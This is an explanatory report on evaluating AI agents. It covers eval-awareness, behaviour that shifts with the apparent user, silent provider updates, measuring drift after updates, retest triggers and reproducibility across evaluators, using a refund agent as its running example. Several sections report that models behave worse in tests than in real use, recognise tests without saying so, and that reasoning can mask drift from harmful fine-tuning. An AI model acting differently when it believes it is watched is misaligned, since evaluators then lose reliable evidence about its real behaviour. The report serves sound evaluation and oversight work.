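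The strongest evidence against the idea that recognising a test makes models behave better comes from OpenAI. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' safety decisions in tests and in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose of the evaluation improved its results substantially, while telling it a wrong purpose made them worse.

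A refund agent that recognises a test might still mistake its purpose. If it treats a test of fraud detection as a test of courtesy, it may refund a rude customer whom it would refuse in real use. Evaluators therefore need to find out what a model infers a test is for, as *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) also recommends, instead of reporting only how often it recognises one.

Experiments that tell a model "this is a test" can also mislead. Nayan and colleagues found that telling models a grader would assess them reduced their compliance with harmful requests from 18.0% to 13.2% on average, and telling them the situation was real reduced it to 12.2%. Since opposite messages had almost the same effect, the models may have been responding to any hint that the request was serious, but an evaluator who tried only the first message would have attributed the drop to the models recognising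 the test.

### The apparent user

A model's behaviour may also depend on who seems to be asking. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested this in *User awareness in frontier models*, which the nonprofit laboratory Transluce published in August 2026. They gave Claude models the same tasks and changed only the apparent user, using 280 user identities divided equally among well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. The tasks included predicting the model's own behaviour in a dilemma, estimating its chance of solving a hard problem, and grading another answer.

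The average effects were small. When answering well-known people in AI, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had predicted and 1.5 points less confident that it could solve a hard problem. It also gave grades that were 0.11 points lower out of 10. Claude was also more cautious with invented employees of the same organisations, whose names it could not have known, though the shifts were smaller.

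Some individuals had much larger effects. When the user was identified as Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in its own predicted behaviour fell by 5.0 points. With the same identity, confidence fell in 22 of 24 models from several developers, although only 16 of those decreases were statistically significant. Not every change was towards caution, as Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests from Askell as suspicious.

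These shifts matter to evaluators, who often use invented names or their own accounts, even though the shifts were not obviously harmful and recognising a user is different from recognising a test. The retailer's engineers should send the same requests from a staff account and from ordinary customer accounts. If the agent is stricter with staff, results from the staff account will make it look safer than it is with customers.

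### Whether an outsider can detect it

Evaluators often look for test recognition by reading what a model writes before it answers, but this misses a great deal. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) distinguished tests from real conversations using the internal activity of all six models it studied. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign that it had noticed a test. The internal signal also poorly predicted which responses would mention a test.

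Newer models may reveal even less. UK AISI found that Opus 4.6 was better than Opus 4.5 at identifying tests but mentioned being evaluated less often (2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0%). Zhong and colleagues found a similar decline in most of the model families they tested, while the effects of the user's identity persisted. A decline in such remarks is therefore not evidence that a model has stopped recognising tests.

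Developers can examine a model's internal activity, but outsiders usually can't, and what developers publish may leave out the most useful figure. Anthropic scored 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts as showing that test recognition had shaped a choice. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company gave little or no estimate of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers can't correct the safety results for the effect of test recognition.

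Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 after preliminary tests in which the model often said that it was being evaluated. The model's system card, Anthropic's February 2026 report on its tests, includes a statement written with Apollo. Apollo received one version of the model on 24 January and another on 26 January. It found no egregious misalignment, but thought it would need substantial further experiments to learn much about the model's alignment. The statement adds that readers should not treat the testing as evidence for or against the model.

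The same model made such remarks often in Apollo's tests but rarely in UK AISI's, so the rate probably depends on the test as well as the model. UK AISI reported finding no sabotage of safety research in three working days of testing, but warned that test recognition made this result less certain. METR (2026) later reviewed Anthropic's risk report on the model and raised the same concern about the company's alignment assessment. It also noted some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed.

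### Sampling real use or building better tests

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that evaluators cannot rely on test environments alone. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, he calls for sampling a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling random interactions for people to review "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen".

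For common failures, Chiodo has the better argument. The retailer can read a random sample of real conversations every week, and those conversations will contain no special clue that people will read them. But Steinhardt's objection is more serious for rare failures, which a weekly sample will usually miss. A test can present the agent with a new kind of fraud before any customer tries it, while sampling can find it only after the retailer has started to lose money.

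Better tests still need to be checked against some real data. *The safe-to-dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that any measure of how realistic a test seems to a model must be validated with evidence from real use. Replaying conversations is a compromise that uses real requests before release. It will miss some rare failures, and OpenAI does not expect its version to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes using replay alongside fixed tests, monitoring and attempts to provoke bad behaviour.

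Developers usually can't share private conversations with outside evaluators, so OpenAI has suggested using public collections of chats instead. In its study, estimates from replaying public chats were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private chats. Replaying public chats is therefore accurate enough to detect a large change in a common behaviour, but not to confirm that a rate is just below an agreed limit.

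The retailer has its own logs, so it can use both approaches to check for unauthorised payments. The approaches are less useful for the insurer's worry that the refund agent could give dangerous help, because few if any customers will have asked it for such help. Evaluators also should not wait until someone receives dangerous help before deciding whether the tests were realistic.

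## Deciding which results still hold after an update

Even a realistic test applies only to the version of the refund agent that was tested. If the developer releases a new version of the model a month later, or the retailer rewrites the agent's instructions, some results may no longer hold. The engineers can't repeat every test after every change, so they need to know what changed and which results depended on it.

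### What can change

The model is only one of the parts that can change. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, point out that governance rules mostly concern the model, while many changes after release happen in the system around it. For the refund agent, the main ones are:

- **Model weights**, the numbers set by training. New weights can alter any decision.
- **System instructions.** A friendlier tone may make the agent give way to customers who plead.
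- **Filters.** A stricter one may block an honest complaint about a broken kitchen knife.
- **Retrieval**, the search that supplies documents to the model. The agent may start reading last year's refund policy.
- **Tools.** The order search may return dates in a new format.
- **Routing**, which decides which model handles a request. A cleverly worded fraud may look simple and go to a weaker model.
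- **Reasoning level.** With less reasoning, the agent may overlook that an order is 31 days old.

The retailer knows about its own changes if its staff log them, but it may not hear about the provider's. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites an incident in August 2025 in which several bugs made Claude Sonnet 4 perform worse. Routing errors alone affected up to 16% of requests, even though customers were calling the same model in the same way.

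Future models may also change with every conversation. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers models that keep adjusting their weights while they serve customers. A refund agent might learn that customers are happier when it approves refunds, and become slightly more generous each week without a new version being released. As of January 2026, frontier models were not learning this way at scale. For models that do, the initiative suggests stating how long a test result remains valid, and retesting automatically once the model has drifted a set distance from the version tested.

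### Product names, snapshots and silent updates

A name like "GPT-5" refers to a product, and the developer can change the version behind it. A snapshot is one fixed version with its own identifier, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. Several developers also offer aliases, names that point to whichever version the developer currently recommends. Abraham and Bucknall traced one alias, deepseek-chat, through ten documented releases in nineteen months. A retailer that tested deepseek-chat at the start of that period would soon have been using a different model from the one it tested, without having changed any settings.

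Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change in behaviour that the provider does not disclose with a named version and a date. This includes a stricter filter that the provider never mentions, even if the weights stay the same, but not an announced new model, even if it is worse than the old one.

The retailer can protect itself from a moving alias by pinning a snapshot, so that its software always requests that exact version. But the provider may still change the filters or routing around the snapshot, and will eventually retire it. The retirement date can depend on who runs the model. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, while Amazon Bedrock listed it until 10 September.

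### How much providers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall scored how much nine companies that serve their own models disclose about changes after release. The average was 16.4 points out of 37, or 44%, and scores ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. They also scored seven hosts, companies that run other developers' models, and six met three of the four criteria written for hosts.

Seven of the nine providers publish numerical safety results, but only Anthropic names the exact snapshot it evaluated, and some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal versions. All nine put version numbers or dates in their model names, though only two publish a list of which snapshot each alias points to.

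None of the nine gives outsiders a way to match a response to the evaluation of the version that produced it. OpenAI's forty-page report on GPT-5, for example, uses the labels "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but doesn't specify which dated snapshot OpenAI tested. Even if it did, the insurer would have to trust that the provider was running the same weights, instructions and filters as in the evaluation.

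Better identification is technically possible. Replicate, one of the hosts, labels each deployment with a hash, a code computed from its contents. An evaluator who records the hash can later check whether Replicate is still running an identical copy.

One person scored all the companies for this study. A co-author checked the evidence but did not score them independently, so a second rater might have given somewhat different totals. A low score doesn't show that a company is careless, because the study measured only what outsiders can see.

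### What happens between versions

Large changes between versions had been documented by 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chishti and colleagues cite the study's finding that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10%, and say this happened without a version change. Kaplan describes the study as a comparison of two versions, so it is better evidence that an update can make a model perform worse than that OpenAI updated a model without announcing it.

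More recently, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, gave successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama models the same prompts for grading search results and compared the models' grades with people's. Newer versions were not consistently better, and the results show that the effect of an upgrade can depend on the prompt. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o Mini gave the same grade as people for 56% of passages in one collection and 60% in another, while GPT-5 Mini did so for 36% and 39%. With a more structured prompt, which turns each query into a set of questions, GPT-5 Mini did better than GPT-4o Mini.

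Yu and colleagues also counted regressions, tasks that an earlier version handled correctly and a later version did not. With the simple prompt, the regression rate from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini was 28.0%. The paper describes such rates as shares of the older model's correct grades, but its accuracy figures add up only if the rates are shares of all grades. If so, the newer model got wrong nearly half of what the older one had got right.

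Regressions also occurred when accuracy improved. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was more accurate than version 3.1 with the simple prompt, but regressed on 5.7% of passages. The rate was only 2.3% between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, and some of that may be noise. Yu and colleagues ran the Gemini Flash models three times and found that overall accuracy barely varied, but they did not report how many individual grades changed from run to run.

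An evaluator who uses an AI grader must also account for updates to the grader. If the refund agent's score falls in the same week that the grader's developer releases a new version, the agent may be as good as before. The engineers can check by having the new grader re-mark old answers and comparing its marks with the previous version's.

Chishti and colleagues compared seven Claude models by hand on 25 programming prompts. Database and authentication code stayed stable, but tasks that required a strict data format failed in new ways. Opus 4.5, for example, wrapped its output in extra data. A refund agent that did this might make the right decision but output it in a format the payment tool couldn't read.

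They also saw a database function written by Sonnet 4 pass its tests one day and fail a security test the next, and suggest the provider had changed something. But some of their prompts passed in one run and failed in another anyway, so the failure could be due to chance.

In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, Liu (2026) makes a stronger claim about a silent update to GPT-4o. One model answered questions using strategies such as working step by step. GPT-4o picked the better of two answers, and the strategies that won were used more often. Liu measured how far the preferences learned on one kind of task carried over to another. In May 2026 the carryover was strong in all eight runs, averaging 1.18 on a scale where 0.5 is substantial. In June, with the same dated snapshot of GPT-4o, it was exactly zero in all eight runs.

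Liu concludes that a silent update is the only plausible explanation, but this inference rests on one experiment. Liu reached GPT-4o through another company's proxy, which could have switched models or failed to pass on the replies. Eight results of exactly zero suggest a fault at least as much as a change in the model's preferences. When Liu repeated the experiment on 27 June through a different service, the strong effect returned. The paper calls that run a replication on the official interface, but says elsewhere that Liu did not attempt one.

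### A higher score with 40 new failures

Suppose the engineers give the same 1,000 refund tasks to the old and new versions of the model. The old version gets 700 right and the new one gets 720. But the new version fails 40 tasks that the old one got right, so the higher total may not be a reason to upgrade.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 660 | 40 | 700 |
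| Old version wrong | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Total | 720 | 280 | 1,000 |

The new version solves 60 tasks that the old one failed and fails 40 that the old one solved, so its score rises by 20. The score would also have risen by 20 if the new version had gained 20 tasks and lost none, or gained 300 and lost 280, so we can't tell from the totals how many tasks regressed. Because 100 tasks changed, the gain of 20 also has a margin of error of about 20 tasks either way.

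The 40 failures may also matter more than the 60 successes. Suppose all 60 are legitimate refunds that the old version had declined, and 10 of the 40 are unauthorised payments. The update has then made the agent more useful to customers but riskier for the insurer. Chishti and colleagues therefore recommend a separate pass mark for each kind of risk, and a review before adoption if the update misses any of them. However, using many pass marks makes false alarms more likely. If an unchanged agent had an independent 5% chance of missing each of 20 pass marks, it would miss at least one 64% of the time.

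Before they investigate the 40 failures, the engineers should run the old version on the same 1,000 tasks again, because its answers also vary from run to run. Suppose it always passes 650 tasks, always fails 250 and passes each of the other 100 half the time. In a typical run, it passes 50 of those 100. In the next run, it fails about 25 of the 50 it passed and passes about 25 of the 50 it failed. The score stays near 700, but an engineer who mistook the second run for a new version would report about 25 regressions.

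If the new version is about as erratic as the old one, perhaps 25 of the 40 failures are noise and 15 are real. To find out which, the engineers can run each of the 40 tasks ten more times on both versions, which takes 800 runs. If the old version completes a task nine times out of ten and the new version only once, the new version has almost certainly regressed on that task. If both versions complete it about half the time, the old version was probably lucky the first time. The engineers have to do this before the provider retires the old version.

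Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a drift statistic, the share of requests on which two versions choose different outcomes, such as paying, declining or asking an employee. If every task in the example ends in a payment or a refusal, the two versions differ on 10% of tasks, while two runs of the old version differ on about 5%. The statistic identifies the requests that need inspection, but it doesn't show whether the update is an improvement, and it misses some errors, such as paying the right customer the wrong amount.

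Abbas and colleagues recommend testing each update on a fixed set of requests and on a fresh one. The fixed set allows a direct comparison with the old version, while the fresh set can include things the fixed set lacks, such as a new kind of fraud.

If the engineers go back to the old version, they will recover the 40 tasks and lose the 60. Yu and colleagues saw the same asymmetry, with regressions on 6.7% of passages after upgrading from Llama 3 to 3.1 and on 21.8% after going back. A retailer that switches to an older model because it has become cheaper should therefore test it as carefully as a new one.

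### Kaplan's drift instrument

An update can also change how readily a model refuses harmful requests or accepts being switched off, even if it handles refunds as well as before. Kaplan's drift instrument, published in October 2026, measures such changes.

1. **Write the questions.** Kaplan used 30 questions on whether the model seeks more power or resources than its task needs, 30 on whether it accepts human oversight, and 35 harmful requests from a public benchmark. A separate AI model labels each reply as aligned or not.
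2. **Run the null test.** Across 40 configurations, two samples from the same model typically differed by about 3 percentage points on self-interest. The difference was statistically significant in 2 of the 40, which is what chance predicts.
3. **Add known doses.** Kaplan fine-tuned the models, meaning that he trained them further, on 6,000 medical questions. He varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all and kept the rest of the training the same. This is like putting known weights on a scale.
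4. **Find the smallest detectable shift.** This is 2.8 times the standard error, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of that size. It was about 3 points for self-interest in the steadiest configuration and between 6.5 and 11 points in others. Halving it takes four times as many questions.
5. **Put bounds on "no change".** If the instrument detects nothing, the evaluator calculates a 90% confidence interval for the shift. If it runs from a fall of 1 point to a rise of 3, the report should give a bound of 3 points either way, because a shift of that size could still be there.

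The main experiment used Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that can reason before it answers. After training in which 75% of the answers were harmful, the model seemed unaffected when reasoning was on. Its share of aligned answers on self-interest was 1.2 points lower than after training on correct advice alone, with a bound of 3 points either way. With the same weights but reasoning off, the share was 30 points lower. The model also gave harmful answers to 42% of new medical questions with reasoning off, compared with 2% with it on.

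Reasoning therefore hid a change that the training had made. In a separate run, even 256 tokens of reasoning, often cut off before the model had finished, reduced the 75% model's shift from 21 points to 5. When at least 90% of the training answers were harmful, the shift still appeared with full reasoning.

A retailer that lowers its agent's reasoning level to save money could change how the agent behaves without changing the model's weights. The engineers should test the agent at every reasoning level they might use, and treat each result as valid only for the level they tested.

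Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals. After fine-tuning on correct medical advice, Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points, and that of Qwen with reasoning off fell by 31. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons in advance, but they agree with earlier work by Qi and colleagues on harmless training data. A retailer could weaken its model's refusals by training it only on polite, accurate refund conversations. Kaplan recommends that organisations with doubts about part of their data train one version of the model with that part and one without it, to separate its effect from that of training in general.

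An overall score can miss such changes. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the score across seven kinds of behaviour fell by an insignificant 2.6 points after fully harmful training, while the self-interest score fell by about 18. Similarly, the overall gain of 20 in the earlier example concealed 40 refund failures.

The study used only two small models, with 8 to 9 billion parameters, and Kaplan caused all the drift deliberately. Nobody knows whether reasoning hides drift as effectively in frontier models. Readings also differed by up to 3 points between servers, which is as large as the smallest shift the instrument could detect. Kaplan ran most comparisons on a single server to avoid this, but a customer of a hosted model can't choose the server.

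The retailer can still check its test against changes of known size without training a model. Its engineers could delete the 30-day limit from the agent's instructions for 5% of the test requests, then for 10% and 20%, and see when the test detects the difference. If the test detects nothing until 20%, a finding of "no change" after an update is very weak evidence that the agent behaves as it did before, because the test could miss smaller changes.

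### Which changes should trigger a new test

Rules often call for a new assessment after a "material" or "substantial" change, but Abraham and Bucknall complain that few rules define these words in terms of behaviour. They propose three triggers for reassessment instead.

- A capability trigger requires a full re-evaluation. It applies if benchmark scores move past a set threshold, refusals change significantly or a new dangerous capability appears.
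- A drift trigger requires the provider to update its documentation. It applies if answers to a large fixed set of prompts shift by more than a set amount.
- A component trigger requires the provider to log and disclose the change within a fixed time. It applies to any change in parts such as the instructions, filters, tools or routing, whether or not anyone has measured an effect.

The component trigger is the easiest to apply, because the provider always knows when it has edited a filter. The other two depend on thresholds, but there are no agreed values for these, and Abraham and Bucknall offer theirs only as illustrations. They also acknowledge that a provider could keep the model's results steady on the chosen prompts while its behavior changed on others.

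The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) leaves more decisions to the developer. The code is a voluntary way for developers of the most capable models to comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories carry out a full risk assessment before release, and again under conditions set out in the code, but don't have to repeat parts that are still appropriate. Between full assessments, they run lighter tests at trigger points they choose and justify, such as a date, an amount of training or wider access for users. They also review their safety framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think something has materially undermined it.

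California's SB 53 is mainly about disclosure. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law as enacted, a developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments in the report. They must also explain publicly how they decide whether a modification is substantial enough to need a report, so each sets its own threshold, but outsiders can read it and object.

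In the United States, a medical device manufacturer can instead ask the Food and Drug Administration to approve a plan for future changes, known as a predetermined change control plan, along with the device itself. The plan lists the intended changes, specifies the tests and required results for each, and assesses the risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, but significant changes outside the plan still need the usual review. For example, a company that sells software for reading X-rays might get advance approval to retrain it on images from new scanners, as long as the retrained software passes a fixed accuracy test.

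Such a plan is useful because both sides agree on what counts as a small change before either has a stake in the answer. It works best for a manufacturer that controls its whole product. The retailer does not, but it could agree on a plan with the insurer for the parts it does control. New wording for a greeting might need only a short test, while a higher refund cap or any change of model would need the insurer's approval. The European and Californian rules are less help here because they deal with large-scale risks, not mistaken refunds.

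### What retesting costs

If each test request costs 10p to run and grade, repeating the 30,000 clean tests behind the limit of one unauthorised payment in 10,000 tasks would cost £3,000. Suppose that one update in ten makes the agent wrongly pay 5% of out-of-policy requests again, and that nobody notices for three months. About 1,000 such requests would arrive in that time, and the agent would wrongly pay 50 of them at £40 each, so the retailer would lose £2,000. The average loss per update is a tenth of that, or £200, so a full retest after every update would cost far more than it saved.

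A much smaller test would catch this problem. If the engineers run 100 out-of-policy requests, at a cost of £10, an agent that wrongly pays 5% of such requests has a 99.4% chance of making at least one mistake. Detecting a large deterioration takes far fewer tests than proving a very low failure rate.

However, finding no wrongful payments in 100 requests would not be enough to renew the insurer's assurance. By the rule of three, the new version could still wrongly pay up to 3% of out-of-policy requests. With 4% of requests outside the policy, that is up to 12 unauthorised payments in 10,000 tasks, when the limit is one. Until the engineers run the full test, the retailer can keep using the old version or ask the insurer to accept a weaker claim.

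A separate check on payments makes updates cheaper, because the agent then needs 3,700 clean tests, which would cost only £370. The engineers can also keep most of their evidence about the check, since a new model doesn't change the check's code. They should still test the check on some of the new version's mistakes, which may differ in kind from the old version's.

This arithmetic works for refunds because a mistaken refund has a price. For harms that have no defensible price, Abbas and colleagues set a fixed limit on probability, which no saving can justify exceeding. Helping with a biological weapon is clearly such a harm. They also warn against counting only the operator's losses. If an update makes the agent refuse more legitimate refunds, the retailer may save money at its customers' expense.

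### What to keep, retest or discard

The engineers can decide what to do with their old results in five steps.

1. Save a record with every result. It should include the snapshot, host, instructions, filters, tool versions, reasoning level and date, together with the agent's full replies.
2. Run a small fixed set of requests every week. If the results differ by more than the old version's normal variation, treat this as an update even if the provider has announced nothing.
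3. When something changes, list the results that depended on it.
4. Compare the old version with itself and then with the new one. Look at each kind of failure separately, at every reasoning level in use.
5. Sort the old results into those to keep, retest or discard.

Discarding a result means no longer using it as evidence about the current system. The engineers should still keep the records, because they will need them for the next comparison.

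| Change | Keep | Retest | Discard |
|---|---|---|---|
| New greeting in the instructions | Failure rates, if a short test finds no drift | A sample of each kind of request | Nothing, unless the sample shows a problem |
| Refund limit cut from 30 days to 14 | Results that don't depend on dates | Requests near the new limit | Old correct answers for orders 15 to 30 days old |
| New date format in the order database | Results for the model alone | Every request that needs an order date | Failure rates that include those requests |
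| New filter | Results for the model without filters | Refusals of honest customers and attacks through the chat window | Claims about what the old filter blocked |
| Lower reasoning level | Tests of the payment tool's code | Everything the model decides | Failure rates at the old level |
| New model snapshot | Test requests, correct answers and tests of ordinary software | Everything the model decides, including dangerous help | All failure rates for the old snapshot |

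An update can undermine one of the insurer's two claims without affecting the other. If the retailer edits its own instructions or filters, a test of whether the model itself can give dangerous help still holds, but the measured rate of unauthorised payments may not. If the model's weights change, both results are in doubt, and the retailer will usually have to rely on the developer for new evidence about dangerous help.

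If the retailer uses an alias and can't find out which version it points to, neither the retailer nor the insurer can tell which row of the table applies. They should then give each result an expiry date, such as three months after the test, and move that date earlier if the weekly requests show a change. Steady weekly results don't justify extending the date, because the weekly set is too small to detect a rise in very rare failures.

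## Getting the same result from another evaluator

Before the insurer relies on the retailer's results, it may pay its own tester to repeat the refund test. If this tester gets a different result, both companies will want to know whether the agent has changed, the difference is due to chance, or the two teams ran the test differently.

### Repeatability and reproducibility

A test is repeatable if the same evaluator can rerun it with the same set-up and get nearly the same result. It is reproducible if another evaluator, with different staff and computers, can rerun it from the written record and get nearly the same result.

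Suppose the engineers run their test many times, and the share of requests the agent handles correctly varies with a standard deviation of 1 point. Several outside testers then do the same, and their averages vary from tester to tester with a standard deviation of 3 points. For one run by an evaluator picked at random:

standard deviation = √(1² + 3²) ≈ 3.2 points

Two runs by the engineers will usually be within 2.8 points of each other, but runs by two different evaluators can be almost 9 points apart. So if the engineers report 90% and the insurer's tester reports 84%, the gap is unremarkable. The engineers could not have learned this alone, because even a hundred reruns of their own test would show only the 1-point variation.

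Two teams can get the same result from an invalid test. If both forget to count store credit as a payment, they will agree on a failure rate that is too low. The Frontier Model Forum therefore treats re-running a developer's test and reviewing its design as separate jobs.

### The joint testing exercises

The most direct evidence of how much evaluators disagree comes from three joint exercises by the international network of government AI institutes. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, published under the network's earlier name, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes the first, from October and November 2024. For that exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model anyone can download, on the same public benchmarks.

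One of these was GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. All three institutes put eight worked examples in the prompt and asked the model to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean institutes used the same eight examples. Their scores still differed by 6.5 points.

The institutes then exchanged code and logs and read the model's answers together. They found they had set different limits on how much the model could write and had used different code to extract its final answers. A model scores zero on a question if it runs out of space before reaching its answer, or if the code fails to find its correct answer. After the teams fixed these problems, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%.

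| Benchmark | Singapore | UK | US | Standard deviation between institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, before the fix | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 3.4 points |
| GSM8K, after the fix | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 0.9 points |
| SQuAD2.0 | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 | 4.7 points |

The British and American institutes gave error margins of 0.6 and 0.5 points for GSM8K, which match the usual standard errors for its 1,319 questions. The remaining 1.6-point gap between their scores is about as large as chance would be likely to produce. But those margins did not account for faults in the test code, and such faults had moved Singapore's score by more than ten times as much.

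SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text doesn't answer. The three institutes' scores on it differed by more than 9 points because they prompted the model differently, not because of a mistake. The American institute asked the model to reason first and spent extra time improving its prompt, while the other two gave only basic instructions. Exchanging code can explain a gap like this but can't remove it, because the institutes measured different things. They suggested reporting the range of scores across prompts and discussed registering experiment plans in advance.

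*Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, 2025) reports that the second exercise examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Feedback from that exercise led the organisers of the third to keep the AI judges' verdicts off the human graders' main sheet, so that the verdicts would not influence the graders.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise, which moved on to agents. One half covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Singapore ran two agents once on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, and institutes from the other countries graded the results in languages they knew. Two AI judges also graded the results. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%.

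Some of these disagreements were about what counts as a failure. When an agent started a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, human judges failed it for doing part of the task, while some AI judges passed it because it had not finished. An insurer and a retailer could disagree in the same way about a refund agent that prepares a forbidden payment and then asks the customer to confirm the amount.

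Human graders also disagreed with each other. They had to decide, for example, whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. Some graders forced doubtful cases into pass or fail, while others more readily marked them as impossible to assess. This choice affects the pass rate because the organisers divided passes by the total number of tasks. If 16 of the 156 tasks are doubtful, a grader who passes them all will report a pass rate about 10 percentage points higher than one who marks them all as impossible to assess.

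The other half of the exercise tested hacking skills. The British and Australian institutes ran these tests with the European Commission's AI Office, whose role the Commission reports in *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). They agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per task, with the same tools and computing budget, and then changed one setting at a time.

Most of the changes made little difference. For example, when the teams took away the agents' tool for running Python, the agents ran Python from the command line instead. Raising the temperature lowered one model's success rate but not the other's. Seah and colleagues suggest this was because the second model's other settings already limited it to the more probable tokens. Another evaluator who knew only the temperature could therefore get quite different results.

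Faults in the test environment may have mattered more. A keyword search found signs of them in 40% of one model's failures and 13% of the other's. Both agents failed all ten attempts at one task, and in at least one of these the agent failed while trying to download a file that the researchers could open in an ordinary browser. Another task's instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another evaluator would reproduce the score by copying the set-up exactly, including this mistake, but correcting the file name would give the same model a better score.

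The agents' inconsistency would also make single runs hard to compare. Two models repeatedly attempted the 79 tasks in one benchmark. One model passed some attempts and failed others on 39 of the tasks, and the other did so on 45. The uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

### What a second evaluator needs

In a guide completed in July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to keep full logs of the model's work and the AI judge's marking, because average scores are not enough. Most of the other things they should record follow from the problems in the joint exercises.

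| What to record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Model version and provider | Two providers can serve the same model with different memory limits or numerical precision |
| Every setting that controls randomness | The same temperature can have different effects |
| The full prompt, including worked examples | Scores can differ by 9 points, as on SQuAD2.0 |
| Length limits and the code that extracts answers | Correct answers can count as wrong |
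| Tools, files and internet access | A task can be possible in one laboratory and impossible in another |
| Instructions to graders, human or AI | Graders can disagree about unfinished or ambiguous actions |
| Runs left out or marked as impossible to assess | The pass rate can change although the agent's behaviour is the same |
| Settings tried and rejected | Readers can't tell how much the evaluator tuned the test |

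The guide also recommends numbering each version of an evaluation and labelling every run as a trial, a tuning run or a final test. Otherwise, someone reading the results later may not know which score the evaluator meant to report. A combined score also needs a list of the tests used to calculate it. NIST had results from only one benchmark of 41 tasks when it estimated the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, so it gave the model a wider confidence interval than the others.

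The insurer's tester can use such a record in three ways. Grading the saved replies again takes the least work, but it checks only the marking, not the agent. Running the engineers' code again also checks the agent, if the same version of the agent is still available. Writing a new test from the engineers' definition of an unauthorised payment takes the most work, but it would also show whether the result depends on their particular requests.

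Even the easiest check can become impossible if the original grader was an AI model that its developer has withdrawn. The US nonprofit National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) faced this risk when it tested how models recommend houses to buyers. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) therefore calls for a written plan for replacing the grader. A set of answers that people have already graded would help, because engineers could use it to compare the old grader with the new one.

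According to the Frontier Model Forum, outside assessors seldom repeat everything and usually concentrate on results that are surprising, important for safety or close to a threshold. Repeating only some results saves money but can bias the outcome. Suppose an agent exactly at the limit has a 50% chance of passing a test. If the retailer repeats the test only after a failure and accepts a pass the second time, that chance rises to 75%. The retailer and the insurer should decide in advance which results to repeat and how to combine the two scores.

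### NIST's draft and the network's guide

The network's guide builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation published in January 2026. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the center describes the draft as voluntary, preliminary guidance, mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems. It covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results.

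The comment period closed on 31 March, but the draft does not appear to be final yet. The center's list of updates at NIST included no final version in early December 2026, though the list is incomplete, since it omits the notice of the January draft. The network's guide still linked to the draft in July.

Princeton University's comment praises the draft's structure but objects that it treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The comment argues that repeated runs should be a basic requirement. It also supports the draft's suggestion that evaluators release transcripts, because nobody can check an agent for rule violations without them. NFHA worries that evaluators could follow every step and still miss racial discrimination because they never set out to test for it.

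The network first agreed on general principles at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight, which amount to the following advice:

- Decide what the evaluation is for before building or running it.
- Describe the methods well enough for others to repeat the work.
- Test the model at its best or under expected conditions, depending on the purpose.
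- Check for faults, for example by reading transcripts, even when resources are short.
- Report each evaluation separately, including the elicitation behind it.
- Make the main findings clear to people who are not specialists.
- Give estimates of uncertainty and make the test resemble real use.
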